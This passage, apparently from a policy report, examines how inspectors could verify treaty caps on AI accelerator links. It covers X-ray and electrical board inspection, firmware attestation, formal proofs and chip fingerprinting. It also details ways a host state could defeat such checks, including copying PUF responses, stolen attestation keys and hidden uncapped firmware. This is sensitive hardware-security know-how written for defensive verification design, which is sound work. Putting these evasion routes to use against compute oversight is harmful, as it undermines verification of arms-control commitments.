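China was also restricting imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that buyers had to keep most of their US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. But sales picked up the following quarter, when Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's Hopper family, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped these sales, a day after the United States issued new export rules, according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales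 to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026). Nvidia's acting chief executive did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent (The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

If the chips cost around $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would have bought about 80,000 of them. If exporters followed the rule, American laboratories certified shipments of that size within a few months, so sampled speed tests seem practical on the scale a treaty would need. It is unclear how thorough the tests were, because no laboratory appears to have published its methods, sample sizes or the number of chips that failed.

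There is also some doubt about BIS, the agency that supervises the laboratories. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, adds that two of them described approvals over the objections of other departments. These reports concern licences, not test results, but BIS makes the decision in both cases.

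### X-raying the board

Examining the board's structure can distinguish a missing link from an idle one, at least outside the chip, which speed tests cannot do. X-rays are the most direct method because materials absorb them to different degrees. By a rough calculation, a copper layer 35 micrometres thick, which is common in circuit boards, absorbs about 8% of X-rays with an energy of 50 kiloelectronvolts. A solder ball half a millimetre across absorbs about 98%, and the board's resin absorbs very little. An image therefore shows the solder joints clearly and the copper wiring more faintly.

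A single X-ray image shows all the board's layers on top of one another, and an accelerator module may have a dozen or more. Tomography separates them by combining images from many angles into a three-dimensional model. In *Non-destructive PCB Reverse Engineering Using X-ray Micro Computed Tomography* (2015), Asadizanjani and colleagues used it to reconstruct the wiring of a four-layer board they had designed and a more complex commercial one. Inspectors would have an easier task because they could align the scan with one of a reference sample and look for differences, such as an extra trace or component.

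A module's size makes it difficult to scan in detail. If a detector 2,000 pixels wide has to cover a module 15 centimetres long, each pixel represents 75 micrometres, about the width of a fine trace. The host would have to remove the heat sink, and inspectors would then have to scan the module in sections and join the results. Long scans also give a larger dose than the brief X-rays that manufacturers use to check solder, and enough radiation can corrupt flash memory, where a board typically stores its firmware. Even a good scan at this scale would not show the transistors inside the chip.

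### Reflections from the wiring

Inspectors can also test individual traces electrically, by a method called time-domain reflectometry. An instrument sends a very short voltage step into a trace and records what comes back. The step continues undisturbed while the trace's impedance, its opposition to a changing current, stays the same. Where the impedance changes from Z₀ to Z, part of the step reflects. The reflected fraction is

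Γ = (Z − Z₀) / (Z + Z₀).

A cut in the trace has effectively infinite impedance and reflects the whole step, while a short circuit has zero impedance and reflects the whole step inverted. If someone has soldered a second 50-ohm wire to a 50-ohm trace, the two in parallel have an impedance of 25 ohms, and a third of the step returns inverted. The echo's delay gives the position of the change. Signals travel about 15 centimetres per nanosecond in a typical board, so the echo from a break 6 centimetres away returns after a 12-centimetre round trip, which takes 0.8 nanoseconds. With a step that rises in 0.035 nanoseconds, an instrument can separate features about 3 millimetres apart.

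Board factories use this method to check that their traces have the right impedance. For an interconnect cap, it could show whether the wires of a supposedly missing link are actually absent. If a trace ends at the connector, the echo returns almost at once. If it runs to the chip, the echo comes later and has a different shape, and the link may be slow only because something inside the chip is switched off. An H100's 18 NVLinks use 72 pairs of wires, so inspectors would want a fixture that plugs into the module's connector and tests each pair in turn. They would also have to look for new connections elsewhere, since a host could solder wires to parts of the board that the fixture doesn't reach.

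### The electrical signature of the power network

Testing every trace on a board would take a long time, so some researchers measure the power distribution network instead, which carries current from the voltage regulators through copper sheets and many capacitors to the chips. Nearly every active component connects to this network, so one measurement can cover most of the board. A chip that a host added to restore a missing link would also need power.

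The network's impedance depends on frequency. Regulators and large capacitors dominate at low frequencies, small capacitors at higher ones, and the chip and its package at the top of the range. Each capacitor has a little inductance as well as capacitance, and its impedance is lowest at the resonant frequency

f = 1 / (2π√(LC)).

A capacitor of 100 nanofarads with 1 nanohenry of inductance resonates at about 16 megahertz. Resonances like this give the board's curve of impedance against frequency a series of dips and peaks, which move when someone adds, removes or replaces a part. To record the curve, an inspector connects a vector network analyser, which sends in one frequency after another and measures the reflection. The board can stay switched off.

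*ScatterVerif* (2022), by Mosavirik, Ganji and colleagues, introduced this as a way to check a whole board with one kind of measurement. It was aimed at supply-chain attacks, such as a spy chip or a counterfeit component, and used statistical methods to separate altered boards from genuine ones. Mosavirik and Ganji worked with Shahin Tajik, whose group at Worcester Polytechnic Institute has since extended the method in several ways. In *PDNPulse* (2022), a different team tried a similar approach on a wider range of hardware. They tested seven commercial boards with seven kinds of alteration, and flagged a board when its impedance curve differed too much from those of genuine boards.

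*ImpedanceVerif* (2023), also from Tajik's group, moved the instrument onto the chip. The group tested a family of commercial development boards with FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can rearrange after manufacture. Part of the FPGA drew current in a controlled rhythm while another part measured how the supply voltage responded. The measurements revealed changes to the board, slight polishing of the chip's package, and a probe held near the package without touching it. Such sensitivity would suit a device that checks itself between visits. But the sensor is part of the chip under suspicion, so inspectors would have to trust whoever programmed it.

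The group's *ChipletQuake* (2025) applies on-chip sensing to packages that hold several chips on a shared base, called an interposer. Someone could swap one of these chips or tap the wires between them. Because the chips share a power network, a sensor in one can detect changes in its neighbours, and even a passive or inactive addition can alter the network's impedance. This work comes closest to the structure of a modern accelerator, which has its processor and memory side by side on an interposer. However, the demonstration used FPGAs. In an ordinary accelerator, the chip's designer would have to build in the sensor circuits, because the owner cannot add them.

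All these methods compare a board with a reference known to be sound, but inspectors who distrust the manufacturer may not have a sound board to use. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) explores whether a computer simulation made from the design files could replace it. Tajik's group built a board with 242 components and three separate power networks. They measured one network through a connector fitted for the purpose, adding its components step by step. The simulation came close to the measurements only once it included the small unintended resistances and inductances of real parts. Inspectors would need such data for every component on an accelerator module, and much of it would come from the manufacturer they distrust.

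The signature may miss violations of interconnect caps because it responds mainly to what is connected to the power supply. A host could restore a link by adding only signal wires, which might barely change the power network. Inspectors would need reflectometry or X-rays to find those wires.

### Backscattering

A group at Georgia Tech uses reflected radio waves to examine the chip itself. As transistors switch, they connect points in the circuit to the supply or to ground, which slightly changes how the chip reflects a radio signal. If a transmitter sends a steady tone at the chip, the reflection contains additional tones, offset from the original by multiples of the chip's clock frequency, and their strengths depend on the circuit. Malicious circuitry that is waiting for a trigger is still connected to the rest of the chip, so it can change the reflection.

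Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019) tested this on FPGA boards in *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*. They trained the detector on one board and tried it on nine others. It detected the dormant circuits in every measurement where they were present and raised false alarms in fewer than 3% of the measurements where they were absent. At a similar rate per board, a site with 2,000 accelerators would give inspectors up to 60 false alarms to explain.

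The group's 2020 paper, *A Novel Golden-Chip-Free Clustering Technique*, describes a method that does not need a known-good board. The group measured 100 FPGA boards, some with a dormant hidden circuit and some without, and sorted them by their reflections. It sorted all 100 correctly, across nine different hidden circuits, even when the trigger was only 0.19% of the size of the original circuit.

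These are the best error rates in this field, but they don't transfer easily to an accelerator. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and 0.19% of that is about 150 million. A hidden switch for a link could be thousands of times smaller than that. The method also depends on differences between boards, so if a colluding maker put the same dormant circuit in every chip, all the chips would fall into one group.

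### From test boards to accelerator modules

No published study appears to have tried power-network signatures or backscattering on a modern accelerator module. Experiments have used development kits, commercial boards and purpose-built designs, most of them much simpler. FPGAs are convenient because a researcher can load a circuit with or without a hidden addition into the same chip, but using the same chip also removes some of the chip-to-chip variation that inspectors would face.

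An accelerator's power network is hard to measure because its impedance is so low. An H100 module can draw 700 watts at roughly one volt, so its supply has to deliver hundreds of amperes without letting the voltage sag, which requires an impedance of around a tenth of a milliohm. The reflection received by a standard 50-ohm instrument would differ from that of a perfect short circuit by about four parts in a million, according to the formula above. Engineers measure such supplies with two connections, one to inject current and one to read the voltage, and inspectors would need suitable contact points close to the chip.

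Small changes are also harder to notice among so many parts. If 200 equal capacitors share a supply, removing one lowers the total capacitance by 0.5%. Manufacturers commonly allow each capacitor to differ from its nominal value by 10% or 20%, so two unmodified boards could easily differ by more than 0.5%.

A fairly simple experiment would settle much of this. Researchers could measure several dozen accelerator modules of one revision, have a skilled workshop alter a few, and give all of them to a team that did not know which were altered.

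### Changes that are not tampering

Because untampered boards vary so much, inspectors would do better to compare each board with its own baseline than with a reference sample. That comparison can't reveal anything the host did before the first visit, so they would still need the reference sample once, at the start. Boards also change in ordinary use, which complicates later comparisons with the baseline.

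Temperature is the easiest cause to control. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, and capacitance also changes with temperature, so a board measured straight from a hot server would not match a baseline taken in a cool laboratory. Inspectors can let the board settle at an agreed temperature before measuring it.

Ageing is hard to reverse, and it changes a chip's electrical behaviour. In *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023), Tajik's group used a portable analyser to measure reflections from chips' power networks and found clear differences between new and artificially aged chips at certain frequencies. The method needed neither test firmware nor machine learning. It is useful for catching used chips sold as new, but an inspector who returns after two years will find that even an untouched board no longer matches its baseline. The inspector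 could instead track many boards with similar use and look for any that drifted differently from the rest.

Some ageing might help inspectors find rework. The ceramic capacitors on most boards lose a few per cent of their capacitance over time and recover it when heated above about 125 degrees, as happens during soldering. A group of capacitors that seem to have aged less than their neighbours could therefore mark a place where someone had reworked the board. Nobody appears to have tested this as an inspection method.

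An honest repair can shift the impedance curve in the same way as an alteration, because it can also replace components and move solder. The host could keep the removed parts and a record of the work, but inspectors would still have to compare the board's structure with the reference sample again, as they did on the first visit, before accepting a new measurement as the baseline. Otherwise, a host could hide an alteration inside a genuine repair.

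## Checking that a firmware lock is still in force

When firmware caps a link's speed, inspectors need to know which firmware the accelerator is running. They can request an attestation, which is a report of the firmware signed with a key that should exist only in that accelerator. Data-centre accelerators can already produce attestations, and cloud customers use them to check a rented machine before sending it secret data. Nobody has yet used one to show a foreign government that a link is capped.

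### How an accelerator starts and reports

An accelerator contains several small processors that start and manage it. The first to run follows instructions in a boot ROM, which is memory that can't be changed after manufacture. The chip also holds the maker's public key, or a hash of it. A hash is a short number computed from a file. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

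The maker signs each piece of firmware with a private key. In secure boot, the boot ROM uses the matching public key to check the signature on the next piece before starting it, that piece checks the one after it, and so on. If a signature is wrong, the device stops.

Nvidia has published few details of how its accelerators check their firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the process for the H100 from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages. A security processor checks the start-up code of a second processor, which controls the rest of the accelerator. That code then checks the main control program before running it. A third processor appears to sign the attestation reports, but Gu and colleagues could not observe how that processor is started because this happens inside the chip.

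Secure boot keeps out unsigned firmware, but it does not tell an outsider which signed version is running. For that, an inspector would go through an exchange like this:

1. The inspector sends the accelerator a large random number.
2. The accelerator gathers its measurements, which are hashes of the firmware and settings it loaded at start-up. An H100 report has room for 64 of them.
3. It signs the measurements together with the random number and sends them back. The host cannot replay an old report, because an old report would contain a different number.
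4. The inspector checks that the signing key belongs to a genuine accelerator. On the H100, a chain of five certificates connects that key to an identity key in the chip's fuses and to Nvidia's root certificate.
5. The inspector compares the measurements with reference values for the approved firmware. A single mismatch means that the device is not in the expected state.

The server only passes these messages along, so inspectors can run the check on their own laptop and do not have to trust the host's CPU. Nvidia's checking software normally downloads the reference values from Nvidia and queries another Nvidia service to see whether any certificate has been revoked. At a closed site, inspectors would have to bring copies of the reference values and the revocation data.

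### What a valid report proves

A valid attestation report shows that a device holding a certain key started with firmware with certain hashes. To conclude that the cap is still in force, inspectors must also assume that this firmware enforces the cap, that the key has never left the chip, that the chip measures its firmware correctly, and that nothing has raised the cap since start-up.

The last assumption is weak on current hardware. Firmware configures a chip by writing to control registers, and the server's administrator can normally write to many of the same registers. Gu and colleagues read the entire 16-megabyte range through which a server accesses the H100's registers. In ordinary operation, about 8% of the locations returned a value. In confidential-computing mode, which shields the accelerator from the server's owner, only 1,042 locations did, or 0.02%. Nvidia has not documented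 what those locations control. Inspectors would need to know whether any register could turn a link back on. They would also need to stop the host from turning off confidential mode, a stored setting whose changes take effect at the next reset.

An attestation report covers only the device that signs it, so a cap held in a switch or network card needs its own attestation. Newer hardware makes it easier to check a whole group of devices. On Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's, the accelerators in a server can encrypt the NVLink traffic between them, and each one releases its keys only after a successful attestation, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). This is part of what an adjustable cap would need. The customer now decides which attestations to accept, but under a treaty that decision would have to depend on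 the inspectors.

### When the maker answers to the host

Treaty inspectors may not be able to trust the maker as cloud customers do. A maker that colluded with the host could hide a switch in the approved firmware, or sign a second image without the cap for the host to load between visits. Secure boot would accept either image. Attestation would expose the uncapped image if the host left it loaded during a visit and the maker had not added that image's hash to the list of reference values.

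Inspectors could keep control of that list by producing it jointly with the host. Baker and colleagues suggest emulating a compliant start-up on a computer that keeps each side's data secret from the other. The host would supply the firmware, and the inspectors would take away only the hashes. Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre for private computations between states, which could serve this purpose. Both sides would need an independent reason to trust the computer, but it could be far simpler than an accelerator because hashing takes little computing power. Producing the list jointly would not reveal a hidden switch in the approved image, so someone the inspectors trust would also have to study the code.

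Another option is to make the chips stop accepting the maker's key once the approved firmware is in place, so that an uncapped image signed with that key would not start. Revoking keys is routine in cryptography, but here it has to happen inside each chip. Nvidia's online service can warn someone checking a report, but it cannot prevent an accelerator from loading firmware. The chip would need a fuse that marks the old key as invalid and somewhere to store a new one. Inspectors could test the revocation on a few boards by trying to load a harmless image signed with the old key.

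Someone must hold the new key, or nobody could repair security flaws. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips reject any update to their control mechanisms unless several international parties have agreed to it. They wanted to prevent one government from misusing the mechanisms, but the same rule could protect a cap. The chip would require two signatures, one from the maker and one from the inspectors. This would stop the maker from removing the cap alone and the inspectors from installing spying software alone. But the inspectors could delay an urgent security patch for a military system, so a treaty would need deadlines for approving patches and a way to settle disputes.

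A two-signature rule would probably have to wait for new chips, because nobody can update a boot ROM after manufacture. As a partial shortcut, a maker might be able to put the inspectors' key in the separate security chip on some Nvidia boards, which also checks the first processor's firmware. But the host could replace that chip much more easily than it could alter the accelerator.

Old firmware is also a problem, because versions from before the cap still have valid signatures. Manufacturers commonly deal with this by storing a minimum version number in fuses, so a chip that has moved to version 12 rejects version 11. This does not prevent the manufacturer from signing an uncapped version 13.

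### The days between visits

Attestation on inspection day cannot rule out that the host ran an uncapped firmware image for months and restored the approved one that morning. Baker and colleagues list several ways to show that firmware stayed in place.

Many devices let their owners turn secure boot off. The simplest option is a firmware update that prevents this. Vendors have tried to make secure boot permanent before, but they left flaws that attackers could exploit. Even without such flaws, the update would block only unsigned firmware.

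The next proposal is a hardware counter that goes up on every clock cycle in which the device runs without properly signed firmware. Inspectors would read it at each visit, and any increase would reveal a violation. The counter has to be large, because at 2 gigahertz a 32-bit counter returns to zero after about two seconds, while a 64-bit one lasts nearly 300 years. It must also keep its value when the power is off, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker could time a power cut to interrupt the chip as it saves the value. If the maker's signature alone counts as proper, running firmware that the maker signed in secret will not increase the counter.

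A running record would catch that image too. At each start, the boot ROM could combine the previous record with the hash of the firmware it is about to load:

Rₙ₊₁ = H(Rₙ, hₙ),

where R is the record, h is the firmware's hash and H is the hash function. If the chip has only ever loaded approved firmware, inspectors can work out the correct record from the number of starts. Loading anything else, even once, changes every later value, and the host cannot change it back. Like the counter, this would need protected memory and a new boot ROM.

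Existing accelerators keep some counts that might help. The H100 tracks how much data passes over NVLink and PCIe, and a total far above what the cap allows would be suspicious. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates such counters as the weakest basis for metering against a determined adversary, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

Baker and colleagues also propose sending attestation requests at random times, with a short deadline for the reply. If restoring the approved firmware takes several minutes, a host that has to reply within seconds cannot restore it in time. Few requests would be needed. If a host runs uncapped firmware on all its accelerators a tenth of the time, the chance that 30 requests at random times all miss it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

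Many military networks, however, are air-gapped, with no connection to the outside world, and Baker and colleagues concede that random requests may be incompatible with this. A possible compromise is to leave a small sealed device on site to send the requests and store the results until the next visit. Storing one pass-or-fail bit a day for each of 2,000 accelerators would take about 91 kilobytes a year. The host could read the whole record before the inspectors took it away, and could ask for a single overall result if it feared that the device might leak secrets. The inspectors would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the device while they were gone.

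The last proposal is to use electricity meters. An accelerator has to restart to load different firmware, and its power consumption drops when it does. A meter can therefore show that a device ran without restarting, but not which firmware it loaded after a restart. Inspectors would need a fresh attestation after each restart, and restarts are common in large clusters. A detailed power record would also reveal how heavily a military was using its accelerators. The host might accept a meter that reported only the times of restarts.

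### Keeping the key in the chip

All of these checks except the meter depend on keeping the chip's secrets and records out of the host's reach. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that researchers with physical access defeated commercial trusted hardware in 2025. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes using software alone to extract the secret behind firmware-version attestation on one line of server processors. These results concern CPUs. An accelerator may be harder to attack physically because it is so densely packaged that an intruder would probably ruin the chip. However, Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's security model does not cover sophisticated physical attacks.

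A host with a stolen attestation key could sign a valid report for firmware that the accelerator was not running. It could use an ordinary computer to answer every random request, so asking more often would not help. *TEE Anchor* points out that machines in tightly guarded data centres are safer from physical attack. But under a treaty, the guards work for the host, which is the party with a reason to attack. Inspectors who rely on attestation therefore also need physical protection that the host does not control, such as seals and enclosures.

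Seals would not reveal an attack carried out purely in software. If researchers found a flaw that allowed such an attack on a capped accelerator, inspectors would have to stop relying on attestation for that model until the maker had fixed the flaw and replaced the keys. Replacing the keys might be impossible if the attacker could steal a secret permanently built into the chip.

### Proving what the firmware does

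Even perfect attestation only identifies the firmware. Someone still has to establish that the firmware enforces the cap in every circumstance, including after a sequence of commands that no tester would think to try. Formal verification can do this by producing a mathematical proof, which a computer checks line by line, that a program satisfies a precise statement for every allowed input.

Until recently, formal verification took too much work for most software. The best-known example of verified software is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. AI has since greatly reduced the work of writing proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's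 Claude model proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

Two features of that project suit a firmware lock. First, its proofs are about the compiled code that a processor runs. If inspectors had such a proof for an accelerator's firmware, they could match it to the hash in the attestation report and would not have to trust the compiler. Second, the proofs assume a RISC-V processor, the type the H100 uses for its security and control functions.

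According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show only that certain test programs finish without crashing or misusing memory, for inputs under 64 megabytes and in a simplified model of a Linux computer. A proof for a cap would have to show that no sequence of commands turns on more links than the treaty allows. That could be a large task, since Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command that the driver can send to the H100's control program. The chip's maker could greatly reduce that task by having a short piece of code run early, turn off the surplus links and lock the setting until the next reset. The proof would then have to cover only that code.

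Without trusting each other's AI, rival states could use proofs that firmware obeys the cap. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that the program that checks a proof is small and rejects any invalid step, so it does not matter if an AI made mistakes while writing the proof. The host's own model could write the proof, and the inspectors could supply the checker. Running the checker on the computer that produced the joint reference values would show the inspectors that the firmware with a given hash obeys the cap, without revealing the code.

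They would still have to agree on what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) stress in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof holds only for its own specification and model of the world, and that writing these has become the hard part now that proofs are easy to produce. For example, if a specification limits NVLink but omits PCIe, the proof would be valid even though the cap is useless.

The model also has to describe the chip, and a proof about the firmware assumes that this description is correct. In the model, for example, writing a zero to a certain register might turn a link off. The proof can show that the firmware always writes the zero, but not that the real register controls the link or that no other circuit can turn the link on. The proof also doesn't cover a host that makes the processor skip an instruction by briefly disturbing its power supply.

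Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that the company Harmonic is using its AI agent to verify hardware as well as software. These AI-assisted proofs apply to the hardware's design files, however, and a dishonest manufacturer could build something else. Attestation is open to the same doubt, because its chain of measurements starts with the boot ROM. Baker and colleagues point out that malicious firmware there could hide its own changes from the attestation report, and that inspectors may have to read the ROM under a microscope.

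## Recognising individual chips and boards

Speed tests, X-rays and attestation apply only to the boards the host shows inspectors. A host could declare 2,000 capped accelerators but cap only 200 of them. If inspectors can't tell boards apart, the host can show them the same 200 ten times as they move from hall to hall. On a later visit, it can hide the boards it has altered and present untouched ones instead.

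During a single visit, inspectors could avoid testing the same board twice by asking the host to bring out every board at once, or by putting a numbered sticker on each board they have tested. Comparing a board with a baseline from two years earlier is harder, because inspectors need a feature that stays with the board and that the host cannot reproduce on another.

### Serial numbers, registries and keys

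The table lists the main candidates, roughly from the easiest to copy to the hardest.

| Identifier | How a host could defeat it |
|---|---|
| Printed serial number or barcode | Print another label |
| Number in rewritable memory | Write the same number to another board |
| Number in the chip's fuses | Have the maker put it in a second chip, or alter the firmware that reports it |
| Secret key in the chip | Extract the key, or get a copy from the maker |
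| Physical unclonable function (PUF) | Record or predict its responses and have another device return them |
| Natural surface texture | Reproduce microscopic relief |
| Added tag with random particles | Reproduce the particles' positions, or move the whole tag |

The order of the last three is debatable. Inspectors can read a texture or a tag with their own instruments, but they usually have to read a PUF through circuits in the suspect chip.

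Any of these identifiers needs a registry, a list of known chips that inspectors can check against. The Next Web (2024) described a proposal to give every AI chip a unique identifier, and in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, regulators compare a chip's position with a registry of chip locations. Scher and Thiergart suggest starting a registry by either physically counting chips in data centres or monitoring the factories. For capped accelerators, each entry would also need a fingerprint, photographs, firmware hashes and a repair history. A military host would probably want the registry to omit its sites' locations.

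Keys are the strongest identifiers accelerators already have. According to Gu and colleagues, an Nvidia accelerator with confidential computing derives its attestation key from a secret in its fuses and measurements of its firmware. An approved firmware update could therefore change the attestation key, so a registry should record the certificate for the permanent identity key instead.

Checking a key gives a yes-or-no answer without measurement error. But Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the key using a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. The host could then copy the key into any number of devices. A fingerprint is harder to transfer because it depends on the physical structure of one object.

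### How a PUF identifies a chip

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit or object whose small manufacturing variations give it a repeatable response that is hard to copy. The simplest kind on a chip uses static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside processors. Each SRAM cell has two opposed halves that are designed to be identical but always differ slightly. When the power comes on, the stronger half determines whether the cell settles at 0 or 1. Most cells settle the same way every time, and the pattern differs from chip to chip.

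Inspectors could use 256 such cells as follows:

1. **Enrolment.** They switch the chip on many times and record the value that each cell usually takes.
2. **Challenge.** On a later visit, they switch the chip on again and request the values of the same cells.
3. **Response.** The chip returns 256 bits. Some cells are finely balanced, so a few bits differ from the record even if the chip is genuine. With a 5% error rate, about 13 do.
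4. **Threshold.** The inspectors count the differences and accept the chip if there are no more than 64, or 25%.

An unrelated chip should differ from the record in about half the bits, or 128. The probability that it differs in 64 or fewer, and so passes by chance, is

P(false match) = Σ C(256, k) / 2²⁵⁶, for k from 0 to 64,

where C(256, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 256. This comes to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. A host that searched a million spare chips for one resembling any of 2,000 enrolled chips would have about a 1 in 2 million chance of finding it.

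The probability of rejecting the genuine chip is

P(false rejection) = Σ C(256, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁵⁶⁻ᵏ, for k from 65 to 256,

or about 10⁻²⁷. This figure is very sensitive to the error rate.

| Bits that differ within a chip | Chance of rejecting the genuine chip | Expected false alarms among 2,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10⁻²⁷ | None |
| 11.4% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About one in a million visits |
| 15% | 10⁻⁵ | About one in 50 visits |
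| 20% | 2% | About 40 on every visit |

Heat can raise the error rate. Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, tested 28 microcontrollers (small, simple processors) of two closely related models. They took the reference reading at 25 °C and repeated it at 10, 25 and 50 °C. The average error ranged from 3.9% to 7.7%, and the worst reading, at 50 °C, was the 11.4% in the table. Errors increased as the temperature moved further from the 25 °C used for enrolment, so here too inspectors should measure at an agreed temperature.

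Ageing has a smaller effect, at least on simple chips. When a cell holds its preferred value, it slowly wears the transistor that gave it the preference, and its two halves become more evenly matched. In *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020) switched 16 hobbyist circuit boards on and off for two years, about 11 million times each. The average error rose from 2.49% to 2.97%. An earlier experiment that sped up ageing with heat and high voltage had suggested a rise from 5.3% to 7.2%. Even an error of 7.2% would leave inspectors a wide margin, but a modern accelerator has much smaller transistors and spends years running hot. Inspectors could limit the effect of ageing by making a new record after each successful match.

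Real bits are also less random than the formulas assume. The chips Wang and colleagues tested differed in 46.8% of their bits on average instead of 50%, which would raise the chance of a false match to about 6 × 10⁻¹³. Some bits may also vary together. *PDF* (2026), a paper on using PUFs to trace copied AI models, gives the example of a 10-bit PUF that distinguishes only as many devices as an ideal 8-bit one. Since SRAM is plentiful, inspectors could compensate by reading several thousand cells instead of 256.

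### Fingerprints measured on GPUs

Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015) showed in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs* that the start-up pattern of a GPU's SRAM can identify the chip. They read the pattern on 17 devices of one older Nvidia model, the GTX 295. Readings from the same chip differed by around 5%, and readings from different chips by 40% to 60%. But after a driver update, much of the memory was blank by the time a program could read it, and a newer Nvidia card did not reveal the pattern either. Clearing the memory is good security practice because it prevents one program from reading another's leftover data. Today's accelerators presumably have usable patterns too, but Nvidia would have to provide a safe way to read them.

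Other methods need only ordinary software. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) surveyed 37 PUFs that work on existing hardware, only one of which used a GPU. That one, G-PUF, runs the chip above its rated speed while it multiplies matrices, and uses the resulting errors as the response. Repeated readings from the same chip differed by 9.9%, and readings from different chips differed by 55.6%. At an error rate of 9.9%, the 256-bit test above would reject a genuine chip about once in a trillion attempts. A host might still object to foreigners running its accelerators above their rated speed.

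Timing puts less stress on the hardware. A GPU has many processing blocks that are nominally identical but differ slightly in speed. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) used only a web page to identify which of ten identical Nvidia GTX 1650 cards had produced a set of timings, with 95.8% accuracy. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting* (Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz, 2025) picked the right device out of 500 in 70% of attempts, compared with 0.2% for random guessing.

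Tee and Happel refined Hohentanner and colleagues' method and tried it on a data-centre accelerator, the H200. One thread in each processing block races to read and increase a shared counter, and the order in which the threads reach it depends on the chip. A number called a seed sets random delays before each race, so every seed gives a different fingerprint.

The researchers rented 24 H200s from a cloud provider and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, making 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They stored eight of every ten runs as the enrolment record and matched the other two to the nearest stored fingerprint. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the closer match from two runs identified the right chip every time, although with so few chips the true rate could be as low as 98.5%.

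This is the best evidence so far that software can distinguish accelerators of the same model, but inspectors need a slightly different test. Tee and Happel's procedure always picks the nearest of the 24 chips, even if the chip being tested was never enrolled. To detect a substitute, inspectors would have to set a maximum distance, as with the PUF threshold, and measure how often genuine chips exceed it. Some might, because Tee and Happel found that runs on the same chip occasionally differed a lot. If 1.5% of genuine chips failed, a site with 2,000 accelerators would produce 30 false alarms, though repeating the test might clear most of them.

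Nobody has shown that these timings remain stable for years. Tee and Happel list the effects of transport, restarts, temperature and the chip's whole working life as open questions. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, partly answer this for a related method, which times how long each processing block takes to reach memory. On an RTX 5090 gaming card, the pattern barely changed during six hours at full load. However, the two cards they told apart were different products, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can distinguish two cards of the same model.

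The timing method is better suited to checking which model a chip is. Nvidia's B200 consists of two pieces of silicon in one package, and memory accesses that cross between them take about 30 clock cycles longer. The timings therefore divide its 148 active processing blocks into two groups of 74. The H200's blocks divide into two groups of 66, and the older V100's don't divide. A host that relabelled one model as another would also have to imitate this timing pattern.

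### Recording, modelling and cloning

All the error rates above concern chance matches. A host that wants to deceive inspectors would try to produce a match deliberately.

An SRAM PUF is vulnerable because it has only one pattern to read. Van Aubel and colleagues warn that anyone with full control of the machine's software could record the pattern and impersonate the machine. The host has that control, so it could copy the pattern from a capped chip and load an uncapped chip with firmware that returns the copy. Inspectors can rely on an SRAM PUF only if they also trust the circuit and firmware that read it. In 2013 researchers in Berlin also cloned the SRAM pattern of a small microcontroller physically, by altering a second chip with a focused ion beam, though doing this to thousands of accelerators would be a huge task.

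Using a different challenge each time prevents simple replay. Tee and Happel propose recording each chip's responses to many random seeds before it is sold, then using each seed only once. Enrolling 20 seeds with eight runs each would take just under eight minutes per chip. But a treaty might also cover accelerators that the host already owns. Inspectors would have to enrol those on their own test machine, with firmware they had checked, because hidden software on the host's machines could record every seed and its response.

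A host might also build a model that predicts answers to new seeds. Researchers have used machine learning to do this for several PUF designs that accept many challenges. Tee and Happel's method is secure only if nobody can simulate the chip accurately within the time allowed for a reply. They say that establishing this would take repeated attempts to break the method. They suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some secret, so that a host could never be sure which one inspectors would run next. Inspectors should also disconnect the board from any network during the test, because the board could otherwise pass the challenge to the genuine chip elsewhere.

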